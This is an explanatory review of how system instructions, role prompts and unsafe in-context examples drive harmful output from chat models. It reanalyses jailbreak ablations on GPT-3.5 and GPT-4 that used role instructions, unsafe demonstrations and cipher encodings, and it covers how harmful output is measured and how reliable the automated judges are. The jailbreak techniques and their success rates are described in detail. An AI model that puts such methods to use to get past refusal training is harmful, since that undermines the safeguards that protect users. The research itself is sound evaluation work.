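# Which parts of a prompt drive harmful output from chat models: system instructions, in-context examples and model generations

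## The parts of a chat prompt and how harmful output is measured

A chat model is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers have trained to hold a conversation and to refuse requests for harmful material, such as help with fraud or with building a weapon. The model receives each request inside a longer text, the prompt, and the rest of that text can make a refusal more or less likely. Researchers who study this effect divide the prompt into components, parts they can remove or replace separately, and try to measure how much each one adds to the harmful output.

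### One prompt, piece by piece

Every chat model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and continues it, as Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains. An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A chat template turns this list into a single token sequence, adding control tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. These control tokens differ between models, even those built from the same base model, and a model performs far worse when it receives the wrong ones.

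Suppose a supermarket runs a cooking assistant on its website. The prompt starts with a marker for the system role, followed by the supermarket's standing instructions: the assistant is a friendly kitchen helper, it answers in two or three sentences, and it must not tell anyone whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Two short exchanges follow, which the supermarket wrote to show the model what a good answer looks like. In one, a user asks how to keep basil fresh and the assistant explains. In the other, a user asks about a mushroom from the woods, and the assistant declines and suggests asking a local expert. Both exchanges carry the same markers as a real conversation. The actual customer's question, about how long to boil an egg, comes next, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model continues from there.

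The names of the slots vary. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights, lists five roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher role. But the "system" slot in that format mostly holds background details such as the current date and how much reasoning the model should do, while the instructions that most people call the system prompt go in the "developer" slot. Because the function matters more than the slot, "system message" here means the instructions that a developer or deployer places before the conversation and that the model is trained to treat as standing orders.

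### Kinds of instruction, kinds of example

A role instruction tells the model who it is or how it must behave. A safety instruction tells it to avoid or refuse harmful content. In the supermarket's system message, the friendly kitchen helper and the three-sentence limit are role instructions, and the mushroom rule is a safety instruction. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts change a model's internal computation, grouped its 20 test prompts similarly. It separated personas (a kindergarten teacher, a Shakespearean actor) from safety rules, and had further groups for minimal prompts, format rules and prompts that lift restrictions. These categories can overlap. One of the safety prompts first calls the model a helpful assistant and then forbids harmful information, so deleting the whole prompt would remove both a role instruction and a safety instruction.

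Examples come in three kinds. An unsafe example pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies, and a benign example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer. In both, the assistant does what the user asks. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, call these harmful and benign compliance demonstrations and insert them as earlier turns of the conversation, as the supermarket did with its basil exchange. A refusal example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the mushroom exchange is a mild example of this kind.

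### Where refusals come from

After its first round of training, on a huge body of text, a model continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it further on conversations, and part of that training raises the probability that a reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal. The model still produces a refusal one token at a time, like any other answer, and each prediction depends on all the tokens before it, including the system message and the examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gave a reason to expect this training to be fragile. It compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of counterparts without safety training at each position in the reply, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. If a reply gets past those tokens without refusing, the training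 has much less effect on what follows. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as the known state of current models, and proposes training that spreads the change over a stage in which the model assesses the request before it answers. An experiment is needed to identify which part of a prompt affects the opening tokens, and by how much.

### What deployed system messages contain

The test prompts in *The System Prompt Illusion* are a sentence or two long, while deployed system messages can run to thousands of words, most of them unrelated to harm. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 system prompts by 62 vendors from four public collections and used a simple classifier to assign each paragraph to one purpose. About 58% of the words covered tools and protocols, such as how to call a search engine or edit a file. Formatting and style took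 up 12.4%, safety policy 5.4%, and identity or persona 2.9%. Among lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 concerned harmful content, a ratio of 11.4 to 1.

The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude give a different impression from the leaked ones. Patsakis and colleagues matched five published prompts with their leaked counterparts. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, with 34.5% on safety policy, while the leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety. Multiplying those averages gives very roughly 1,100 words of safety text in the published version and 1,800 in the leaked one. Safety takes up a smaller share of the leaked prompts, despite the higher word count, because they contain so much text on tools.

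These numbers are uncertain because most of the 407 files are leaks or reconstructions that nobody can verify, and the classifier got 35 of 48 sampled paragraphs right in what Patsakis and colleagues themselves treat as a pilot check. Roles are also far more prominent in an earlier, larger collection. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) examined 1,309 system prompts and found role and identity in over 40% of the text segments for single-purpose assistants and over 25% for general-purpose ones. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies count. Patsakis and colleagues assign a mixed paragraph entirely to its dominant purpose and count words, whereas Neumann and colleagues check segments for each topic. The Neumann collection also consists mainly of small custom chatbots, for which the persona is most of the product.

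Both teams warn against judging the importance of part of a prompt by its length, since one short sentence can determine what a model will refuse. Neither team tested any model's behaviour.

### Four rates from the same hundred responses

Suppose a researcher picks 20 harmful requests, sends each one five times with the same system message and examples, and reads the 100 responses. Sixty are refusals, 12 are garbled or off topic, and 10 are on topic but harmless. The remaining 18 are harmful and come from nine of the 20 requests.

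| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafety rate | Responses that a judge labels harmful, out of all responses | 18 of 100, or 18% |
| Compliance rate | Harmful requests that the model does not refuse, whatever the quality of the answer | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Attack success rate (any of five tries) | Requests with at least one harmful response | 9 of 20, or 45% |
| Validity rate | Responses that are intelligible and relevant to the request | 88 of 100, or 88% |

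The same outputs give 18%, 40% or 45% depending on the measure, and an author could fairly call any of these the model's failure rate. The compliance rate is high because Dai and Patel compute it as one minus the fraction of queries the model refused, which counts the twelve garbled responses as compliance.

The validity rate, which counts a clear refusal as valid, helps show whether removing part of a prompt has made the model safer or just less coherent. Suppose that removing the examples turns fifteen of the eighteen harmful responses into nonsense. The unsafety rate drops from 18% to 3%, but the model refuses no more often than before. The compliance rate is still 40%, while the validity rate has fallen from 88% to 73%.

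Attack success rate is a measure from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The name is misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it usually measures the share of goals that an attacker reaches, and the share of attacks that work can be much lower. The invented set would give 18% on average with one try per request. It gives 45% with five tries, and more tries would raise the rate further. A request that has a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of at least one in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two methods, which reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The higher rate was based on the best-scoring of 392 responses per request, and the lower rate on a single response.

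A poor choice of requests can also make any of these measures unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a well-known evaluation. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly fine in two. A high compliance rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence of harm.

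### Judges, and who checks them

Somebody has to decide which responses are harmful. Dai and Patel ran 2,808 evaluations for each arrangement of examples, far more than a small team can read, so they used an automated judge, a second model that reads the request and the response and returns a verdict. Judges make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge labels harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. If *a* is the true share of harmful responses, *T* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *F* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then the rate it will report, on average, is

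*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 18%, a judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% will report 16.2% + 8.2%, or about 24%.

Constant judge errors are tolerable when comparing two prompts. If *T* and *F* stay the same, the measured difference is the true difference times (*T* − *F*), so when *T* − *F* is 0.8, a real change of 20 points is measured as 16. The comparison becomes misleading when the error rates differ between the prompts or systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both produce harmful output half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge correctly flags 76% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. Experiments on prompt components seem vulnerable to this problem,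 because removing a role instruction may well change both the tone and content of the answers, and tone affects judges' scores. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this with 6,642 responses, most produced under attack, from four open-weight models. Human labellers used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. They scored willingness to comply, even where the instructions would not have worked. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. (The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.) Agreement among the judges did not guarantee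 accuracy, since on some types of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

That result is bad, though less sweeping than the title suggests. People labelled only the responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, so they never saw the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the output in such tests. A judge could do poorly on those flagged responses and still get most of an ordinary batch right. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) is more favourable, finding automated judges a viable alternative to human evaluation for basic quality and security assessments, with human experts still the gold standard.

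The consistency of LLM judges also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges gave the same verdicts on the same answers in six languages. Their verdicts were mostly consistent for violence and crime, but much less so for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Raw agreement hid some of the inconsistency. When judging whether responses to advice requests were refusals, one judge gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time. Nearly all of those verdicts were "no", so that much agreement would be expected by chance, and the judge scored zero on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

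Researchers can correct for a judge whose errors they have measured. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. In the invented set this turns 24% into 16%, a little under the true 18%, because the correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into the estimate. In the simplest case that means solving the formula above for *a*, which recovers the 18% exactly if *T* and *F* are known for the outputs in question, but researchers seldom know them for every version of a prompt.

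### The question in exact form

The probability that a response is harmful, *p*, depends on the model, the request, the role instructions, the safety instructions and the examples. For a given harmful request, the question is how much of *p* is due to each of the other components, and in which models. The request is held fixed because a change in *p* could otherwise reflect a more harmful request. Developers replace their models in generations (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5) that differ in both capability and safety training, so a share measured on one generation may not carry over to the next. The shares also need not add up to the whole, because a role instruction and a set of unsafe examples might each have little effect alone but a large effect together. Detecting this requires an experiment that removes them both separately and together.

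## How removing a component measures its contribution: the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024). They started from a prompt that got two OpenAI models to answer harmful requests. They removed its role instruction in one test and its unsafe examples in another, and also sent the requests with neither. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the rates of harmful output don't describe its current models. But four of those rates are enough to calculate every common measure of a component's contribution, and their results differ widely.

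### What the researchers did

The requests came from a Chinese safety benchmark. Yuan and colleagues took 199 requests from each of 11 of its categories, machine-translated them into English and corrected the translations by hand. The removal tests use the 199 requests about crime, such as a question about trading counterfeit money online.

The full prompt contained a role instruction, three unsafe examples and the request. Human annotators wrote the answers in the examples, and all 199 requests used the same three examples. One version of the test was entirely in plain English or Chinese. In the others, the examples and the request were encoded, the model usually replied in the same encoding, and a program decoded the reply before scoring. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked its most probable next token, and collected one reply per request.

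GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was harmful. Two people checked a sample of 50 replies per setting, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs 96.3% of the time on average, with a range from 79.2% to 100%. For the full prompt in plain English, agreement was 100% on GPT-3.5's replies and 97.9% on GPT-4's.

### Four rates in plain English

The plain-English results are the best place to start, because nearly all the replies were intelligible and the judge was nearly always right. These are the unsafety rates:

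| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0% | 0% |
| Request and unsafe examples | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Request and role instruction | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| Request, role instruction and unsafe examples | 38.2% | 70.9% |

The number of replies went from 0 to 2, 6 and 141 out of 199 for GPT-4, and from 0 to 7, 25 and 76 for GPT-3.5.

The removal effect of a component is the rate with the full prompt minus the rate without that component. For GPT-4, removing the role instruction lowers the rate from 70.9% to 1.0%, an effect of 69.9 points. Removing the examples lowers it to 3.0%, an effect of 67.9 points. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude that the component removed caused almost all of the harm. The two effects sum to 137.8 points, although the full prompt raised the rate by only 70.9 points.

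The addition effect is the rise in the rate when a component is added to the bare request. For GPT-4, it is 3.0 points for the role instruction and 1.0 for the examples. These effects sum to 4.0 points, about a twentieth of the total rise, while the removal effects sum to nearly twice the total rise. Both sums are calculated correctly from the same four numbers.

The reason is that most of GPT-4's harmful replies appeared only when both components were there. Taking away either one eliminates those replies, so the removal effects count them twice. Adding either one alone never produces them, so the addition effects leave them out. The interaction measures how many there are:

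*I* = *p*(both) − *p*(role only) − *p*(examples only) + *p*(neither)

*I* is 70.9 − 3.0 − 1.0 + 0 = 66.9 points for GPT-4 and 38.2 − 12.6 − 3.5 + 0 = 22.1 points for GPT-3.5. With two components, the removal effects always sum to the total rise plus *I*, and the addition effects to the total rise minus *I*. For GPT-4, the removal effects sum to 70.9 + 66.9 = 137.8 points and the addition effects to 70.9 − 66.9 = 4.0 points.

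Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate what fraction of a disease would disappear if a risk factor were removed, because the fractions for different factors can add up to more than the whole disease. One remedy is to remove the factors in sequence and credit each with the further reduction in disease. In an example from *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%, which leaves 10.0% for dust. These fractions add up to the combined total, but dust would get a different figure if it were removed first. The epidemiologists Eide and Gefeller therefore proposed averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

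That average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. With two components there are only two orders. Adding the role instruction to GPT-4's prompt first credits it with 3.0 points and the examples with the remaining 67.9. Adding the examples first credits them with 1.0 point and the role instruction with 69.9. The averages are 36.45 points for the role instruction and 34.45 for the examples, which sum to 70.9.

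| Effect on the unsafety rate, in points | GPT-3.5, role | GPT-3.5, examples | GPT-4, role | GPT-4, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 34.7 | 25.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 |
| Addition | 12.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 23.65 | 14.55 | 36.45 | 34.45 |

For GPT-4, the Shapley split is mostly a convention. Each component's share is its addition effect plus half of the interaction, and the interaction makes up 94% of the total. Halving the interaction is fair, but it doesn't show which component was responsible for the harmful replies. The two shares differ only by the difference between the addition effects, which is 2.0 points, or four replies. It is more useful to say that neither component had much effect alone but the two together had a large one. GPT-3.5 is a more mixed case. Its role instruction produced 25 harmful replies without any examples, so part of the harm is due to the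 role instruction alone.

The plain-Chinese results follow the same pattern. GPT-4's rates were 0% for the bare request, 0.5% with the examples, 4.5% with the role instruction and 53.3% with both, for an interaction of 48.3 points. GPT-3.5's rates, in the same order, were 0%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 35.7%, for an interaction of 23.7 points. The requests are translations of each other, so this is not an independent replication.

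### More than two components

With more components the bookkeeping grows quickly, because *k* components have 2^*k* combinations. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, handle this with a regression. They code each component as 1 if it is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and they multiply two codes together to represent an interaction. Applied to GPT-4's four rates, the equation is

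*p* = 0 + 3.0 × *role* + 1.0 × *examples* + 66.9 × *role* × *examples*.

The coefficients on single components are the addition effects. A reader who ignores the product term and looks only at the coefficients for the role instruction and the examples would conclude that neither component matters.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested all eight combinations of three components of a harmful request: the topic, the requested action and a phrase asking for detail. They measured how often a model called a web tool. They define a component's main effect as its average effect over the four combinations of the other two. With only two components, the main effect equals the Shapley value. With three, the two measures differ because the main effect gives the four combinations equal weight, while the Shapley value gives one third to the combination with neither of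 the other components, one third to the combination with both, and one sixth to each combination with only one.

Interactions are not always as large as GPT-4's. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers use to build agents, such as planning instructions and access to tools, and measured how well the models answered ordinary questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark, an equation with no interactions explained 92% of the variation in scores between combinations, and it predicted held-out combinations better than an equation with every pairwise interaction. Some components still helped in one context and hurt in another. Adding a self-review instruction to tool access lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's from 0.369 to 0.441.

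Researchers still often remove one component at a time because it takes much less compute. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark that includes a task where a model must predict which component's removal would most affect its output. The answer is clear when the components act separately. In a case like GPT-4's in 2023, two components would be nearly tied, at 69.9 and 67.9 points, and the tie would not show that both numbers count the same replies.

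### The same rates as odds

A rise from 0% to 10% counts the same in percentage points as a rise from 40% to 50%, but the two may not reflect equal effects. A model that almost always refuses may need a large push before its unsafety rate moves, whereas the same push would change the rate a lot for a model that refuses about half the time. Two components that each give a fixed push, with no extra effect when combined, could then appear to interact strongly.

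The log-odds scale allows for this. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%. Lauziere and colleagues use logistic regression, which works on this scale, when the outcome is yes or no.

The bare request's rate of harmful replies is 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both harmful and harmless replies in every cell, so that 0 harmful replies out of 199 becomes 0.5 harmful and 199.5 harmless.

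| Log-odds of a harmful reply | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | −5.99 | −5.99 |
| With unsafe examples | −3.25 | −4.37 |
| With role instruction | −1.92 | −3.39 |
| With both | −0.48 | 0.88 |
| Interaction | about −1.3 | about +2.7 |

The interaction is still positive for GPT-4 but has become negative for GPT-3.5, where the two components together now have a smaller effect than expected from their separate effects.

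That negative sign depends on the half count added to the empty cell to avoid an infinite value. If GPT-3.5 had given two harmful replies to the bare requests, the interaction would have been about +0.3. It would be zero if the model's true rate of harmful replies to bare requests were about 0.9%, and a model with that rate would still give none in 199 tries about one time in six.

GPT-4's result is more robust than GPT-3.5's but still uncertain. Its interaction would turn negative only if the true rate on bare requests were below about 1 in 5,700, which a sample of 199 requests cannot rule out. The interaction's standard error is roughly 1.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5, and most of that error comes from the empty cell.

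The comparison between the two models is more robust. The bare-request rate enters both interactions in the same way, so it cancels if the two models had similar rates. The interactions then differ by about 4.0 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.9. If the baselines were similar, the two components reinforced each other more in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 on either scale. Each component also raised the rate on both scales, with or without the other. However, the finding that the components interacted in GPT-3.5 does not hold in log-odds.

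Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Someone who runs a service and wants to know how many harmful replies a change would prevent should use percentage points. Log-odds are better for testing whether two components work independently inside the model, but only if the bare request produces enough harmful replies to measure, which it often doesn't with safety-trained models.

### Whether the role instruction matters more for GPT-4

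Yuan and colleagues conclude that the role instruction is generally more important for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. They attribute this to GPT-4's greater ability to understand and produce the encodings, and they consider the role instruction the key to doing so. GPT-3.5 could produce intelligible replies in five of the seven settings they tested. The table gives the unsafety rate with the full prompt, then without the role instruction.

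| Setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 38.2% → 3.5% | 70.9% → 1.0% |
| Plain Chinese | 35.7% → 5.5% | 53.3% → 0.5% |
| Chinese encoding A | 39.2% → 36.7% | 46.2% → 2.5% |
| Chinese encoding B | 26.6% → 29.2% | 10.7% → 0.0% |
| English encoding A | 37.2% → 14.6% | 68.3% → 57.8% |
| English encoding B | not usable | 55.3% → 60.8% |
| English encoding C | not usable | 73.4% → 52.8% |

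The two Chinese encodings, which Yuan and colleagues cite, support their claim. In encoding A, removing the role instruction eliminated nearly all of GPT-4's harmful replies but barely changed GPT-3.5's. In encoding B, GPT-4's rate dropped to zero while GPT-3.5's rose by 2.6 points, well within sampling error.

English encoding A, the only English encoding that both models could use, contradicts the claim. Removing the role instruction lowered GPT-4's rate of harmful replies by 10.5 points, or about 15%, and GPT-3.5's by 22.6 points, or about 61%. But the 12.1-point difference between these drops has a rough 95% margin of 12.6 points if the runs are treated as independent samples. The difference is clearer on the log-odds scale, at 0.79 with a margin of 0.64. The judge also agreed with people least often in this setting, on only 79.2% of GPT-3.5's replies. Constant judge error rates would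 have made GPT-3.5's measured drop smaller than the real one, but error rates that changed when the role instruction was removed could have made it larger or smaller.

In the plain-language tests, which model the role instruction affected more depends on the measure. Removing it cut GPT-4's rate of harmful replies by 69.9 percentage points in English and 52.8 in Chinese, compared with 34.7 and 30.2 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 started from a higher rate, but its relative drop was also larger, at about 99% in both languages, compared with 91% in English and 85% in Chinese for GPT-3.5. The addition effect was larger for GPT-3.5, which gave harmful replies 12.6% of the time in English and 6.5% in Chinese with the role instruction alone, compared with 3.0% and 4.5% for GPT-4.

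So "generally" is too strong. The role instruction mattered more for GPT-4 in the Chinese encodings and probably less in English encoding A. When the prompts were in plain language, GPT-4's harmful replies depended more on the combination of the role instruction and the examples, but that result describes their interaction, not the effect of the role instruction alone. English encodings B and C add to the doubts because GPT-4 kept most of its harmful replies there without the role instruction. Perhaps the examples were enough to teach GPT-4 those encodings, so the role instruction added little, but the paper doesn't test this.

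### Harmless replies and unreadable ones

An encoded reply can fail to be harmful because the model refused or because it wrote gibberish, so people checked whether replies were valid, using 50 replies to the full prompt in each setting. In the five encodings in the removal tests, 86% to 100% of GPT-4's replies were valid. For GPT-3.5, 48% were valid in English encoding A, 52% in Chinese encoding A and 72% in Chinese encoding B.

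In English encoding A, GPT-3.5's unsafety rate was 37.2% and GPT-4's was 68.3%, but GPT-3.5's lower rate may well reflect poor command of the encoding rather than caution. Only about half of GPT-3.5's replies were valid, meaning that they made sense. If all the harmful replies were among the valid ones, about 78% of GPT-3.5's valid replies were harmful, compared with 68% of GPT-4's. The 78% is a rough estimate because the validity rate comes from only 50 replies.

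The assumption that gibberish never counts as harmful also needs checking. Chouldechova and colleagues collect reports of judges that label nonsense as a successful attack, including one study whose judge flagged replies containing only control tokens. The human checks by Yuan and colleagues would probably have missed such errors, because people seem to have checked the judge only on replies that made sense. The published accuracies fit the counts of valid replies, not the full samples of 50. For example, 79.2% is 19 out of 24, and 24 is 48% of 50.

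The problem is especially serious when the examples are removed, because in the encoded settings they also show the model how to write in the encoding. Without them, GPT-3.5 produced almost no valid replies in any of its three encodings, and GPT-4 produced almost none in English encodings B and C. Yuan and colleagues rightly print a dash for these cases instead of a rate. An unsafety rate near zero would have looked like proof that the unsafe examples caused all the harm, when the model might have been no more likely to refuse than before, but unable to write a valid reply.

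A better test by Yuan and colleagues replaces the three unsafe examples with benign ones in the same encoding. The benign examples still show the model how to write its reply, and the researchers found that using them removed the problem of invalid output. All the rates below were measured with the role instruction in place.

| Setting | GPT-3.5: unsafe examples | GPT-3.5: no examples | GPT-3.5: benign examples | GPT-4: unsafe examples | GPT-4: no examples | GPT-4: benign examples |
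|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 38.2% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 70.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Plain Chinese | 35.7% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 53.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Chinese encoding A | 39.2% | invalid | 43.7% | 46.2% | 15.7% | 1.5% |
| Chinese encoding B | 26.6% | invalid | 13.6% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| English encoding A | 37.2% | invalid | 22.6% | 68.3% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| English encoding B | not usable | not usable | not usable | 55.3% | invalid | 39.7% |
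| English encoding C | not usable | not usable | not usable | 73.4% | invalid | 25.6% |

When the examples contained only harmless questions and helpful answers, GPT-4 gave harmful replies at most 2% of the time in five of the seven settings, so the harm in those settings depended on the examples being unsafe. In English encodings B and C, GPT-4 still gave harmful replies to 39.7% and 25.6% of the requests with benign examples. The rate in encoding B was 55.3% with unsafe examples, so their unsafe content accounts for 15.6 percentage points. The other 39.7 points came from some mix of the encoding itself, the role instruction and the benign examples, and a prompt filter that looked only for harmful examples would have missed those replies.

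The result for GPT-3.5 in Chinese encoding A is even odder, since its rate was 4.5 points higher with benign examples than with unsafe ones. Chance could easily produce this gap of nine replies. At the least, the unsafe content had no visible effect in that setting.

### Deletion, replacement and what counts as absent

Deleting the examples and replacing them measure different things, and the results can differ widely. In GPT-4's Chinese encoding A, deletion lowered the rate by 30.5 points and replacement by 44.7. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat this as a general feature of methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. Anyone using such a method has to choose how to remove a part and, separately, how to summarise its influence. The removal effect and the Shapley value are two ways to summarise influence, and choosing between them does not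 settle whether to delete the examples or replace them.

The plain-English results for GPT-3.5 show that the Shapley split can depend heavily on whether the unsafe examples are deleted or replaced with benign ones. When they are deleted and the role instruction is kept, the rate is 12.6%, and the split gives 23.65 points to the role instruction and 14.55 to the examples. When they are replaced with benign examples, the rate is 2.5%. Nobody measured benign examples without the role instruction. If that rate was zero, as it was for the bare request, the split becomes nearly even, with 18.6 points for the role instruction and 19.6 for the examples, and the interaction grows from 22.1 to 32.2 points.

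Both splits are valid, but they measure different things. Deletion measures the difference between having unsafe examples and having none, which includes the effects of their number, length, format and content. Replacement holds most of these fixed, but the benign examples have an effect of their own. In every plain-language and encoded setting where both tests worked, the rate was lower with benign examples than with none, so the replacement effect includes whatever safer behaviour the benign examples encourage. Deletion is the relevant test for a developer deciding whether to remove a block of examples from a product, while replacement is closer to what a researcher needs to find out whether the unsafe content matters.

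Yuan and colleagues also replaced a single term in the role instruction with the name of an ordinary language and changed nothing else. On plain English text, GPT-4's unsafety rate dropped from 70.9% to 1.0%, the same drop as when they deleted the whole instruction. On plain Chinese text, it dropped from 53.3% to 9.6%, compared with 0.5% after deletion. Because the replacement left the prompt almost as long as before, this is good evidence that the shorter prompt was not the main reason deleting the role instruction had such a large effect. They report no such test for GPT-3.5.

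A model's behaviour can change when its prompt gets longer, whatever the extra text contains, so length needs a separate check. Lauziere and colleagues included a meaningless filler token among their instructions to measure this effect. Liu compared prompts of matched length and concluded that context length did not explain why extra components hurt performance. Yuan and colleagues used equal numbers of benign and unsafe examples but did not report whether the two sets matched in length.

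Replacing a component with a neutral phrase has its own confounds, because it changes the words, the meaning and sometimes how natural the request sounds. Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful topic and the requested action with neutral phrases, but deleted the phrase asking for detail. Replacing the action raised the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the topic and 7 for deleting the phrase asking for detail. The effect of replacing the action ranged from −6.1 to 40.1 points across seven models. Because of the confounds, they describe the 19 points as the effect of the component as they constructed it, and suggest writing pairs of requests with minimal differences to separate the explanations. They could split only 147 of their 296 requests into three clean parts, so their result applies to requests that can be divided this way.

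Yuan and colleagues' test of the role instruction has a similar problem in the encoded settings. The prompt there also explained how the encoding works, and they seem to have removed that explanation along with the role instruction. Without it, the model may have been unable to read the request, so the measured effect may not come from the role alone. This may partly explain why the effect of removal varies so much from one encoding to another.

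### Sampling error

With 199 requests, a rate of 70.9% has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, and 38.2% has a margin of about 7. The interactions in plain English, 66.9 and 22.1 points, have margins of about 7 and 9, so both are clearly above zero on the percentage-point scale. Smaller differences are less certain. In English encoding B, GPT-4's rate rose from 55.3% to 60.8% without the role instruction, but this difference has a margin of nearly 10 points and may be due to chance.

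These margins are approximate because they treat each run as a new sample of requests, although all the runs used the same 199. Comparing the runs request by request would probably narrow the margins, but that requires the verdict on each request, not just the percentages.

The confidence intervals also cover only one source of chance, the choice of requests. The same three examples preceded every request in a setting, so the study tested 199 requests but only one set of unsafe examples and one set of benign ones. Three different examples might have given quite different rates, and adding more requests would not reveal this. A different wording of the role instruction might also have changed the rates, and Yuan and colleagues tried only a few variants. A stronger design would draw several sets of examples and several wordings at random, run all the combinations with each, and report how much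 the effects vary between sets. Chouldechova and colleagues stress a related point, that confidence intervals account for sampling variation but not for systematic measurement error.

An untested component can also affect the results. Yuan and colleagues tried the full plain-English prompt on other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 2, which gave harmful replies 16% of the time in its 7-billion-parameter version, 24% at 13 billion and 0% at 70 billion. The researchers ran the largest version through a public demo, and they suspect that the demo's prompt included its own safety instruction. The 0% result may therefore not be due to better safety training.

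## System instructions that raise harmful output: roles, permissions and style rules

System messages can also raise the rate of harmful output, sometimes without mentioning harm. The supermarket in the earlier example could give its cooking assistant a persona, such as a foul-mouthed chef. It could permit or order the assistant to insult customers. It could set a style rule, such as matching each customer's tone and never being dull. Or it could order the assistant to use its tools eagerly and look up a customer's account before every answer.

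These instructions probably work in different ways. A persona changes which replies are likely without ordering any of them. For example, a foul-mouthed chef's next line is more likely to contain an insult than a polite assistant's. A permission or an order directly opposes the refusal training, and it comes from a source that the model has learned to obey. A style rule can unintentionally discourage refusals, because a flat refusal breaks a rule to be entertaining or to match the customer's tone. An instruction to use tools eagerly makes the model act before it writes any reply. Refusal training seems to work mostly through the first few tokens of a reply, so it may have little effect on an action that comes earlier.

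### Why system messages carry weight

The priority order of roles in OpenAI's models dates from 2024, when Wallace and colleagues at the company proposed the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's later work on the same problem, gives the original order as system message, user message and tool output. OpenAI has since added developer messages between system and user messages. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 team created examples of conflicting instructions and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them.

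Guo and colleagues write the ranking as a procedure. It starts with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses. Each source *i*, from the highest-ranked down, has a set *C*ᵢ of responses that satisfy its instructions, and the procedure narrows the options where it can:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

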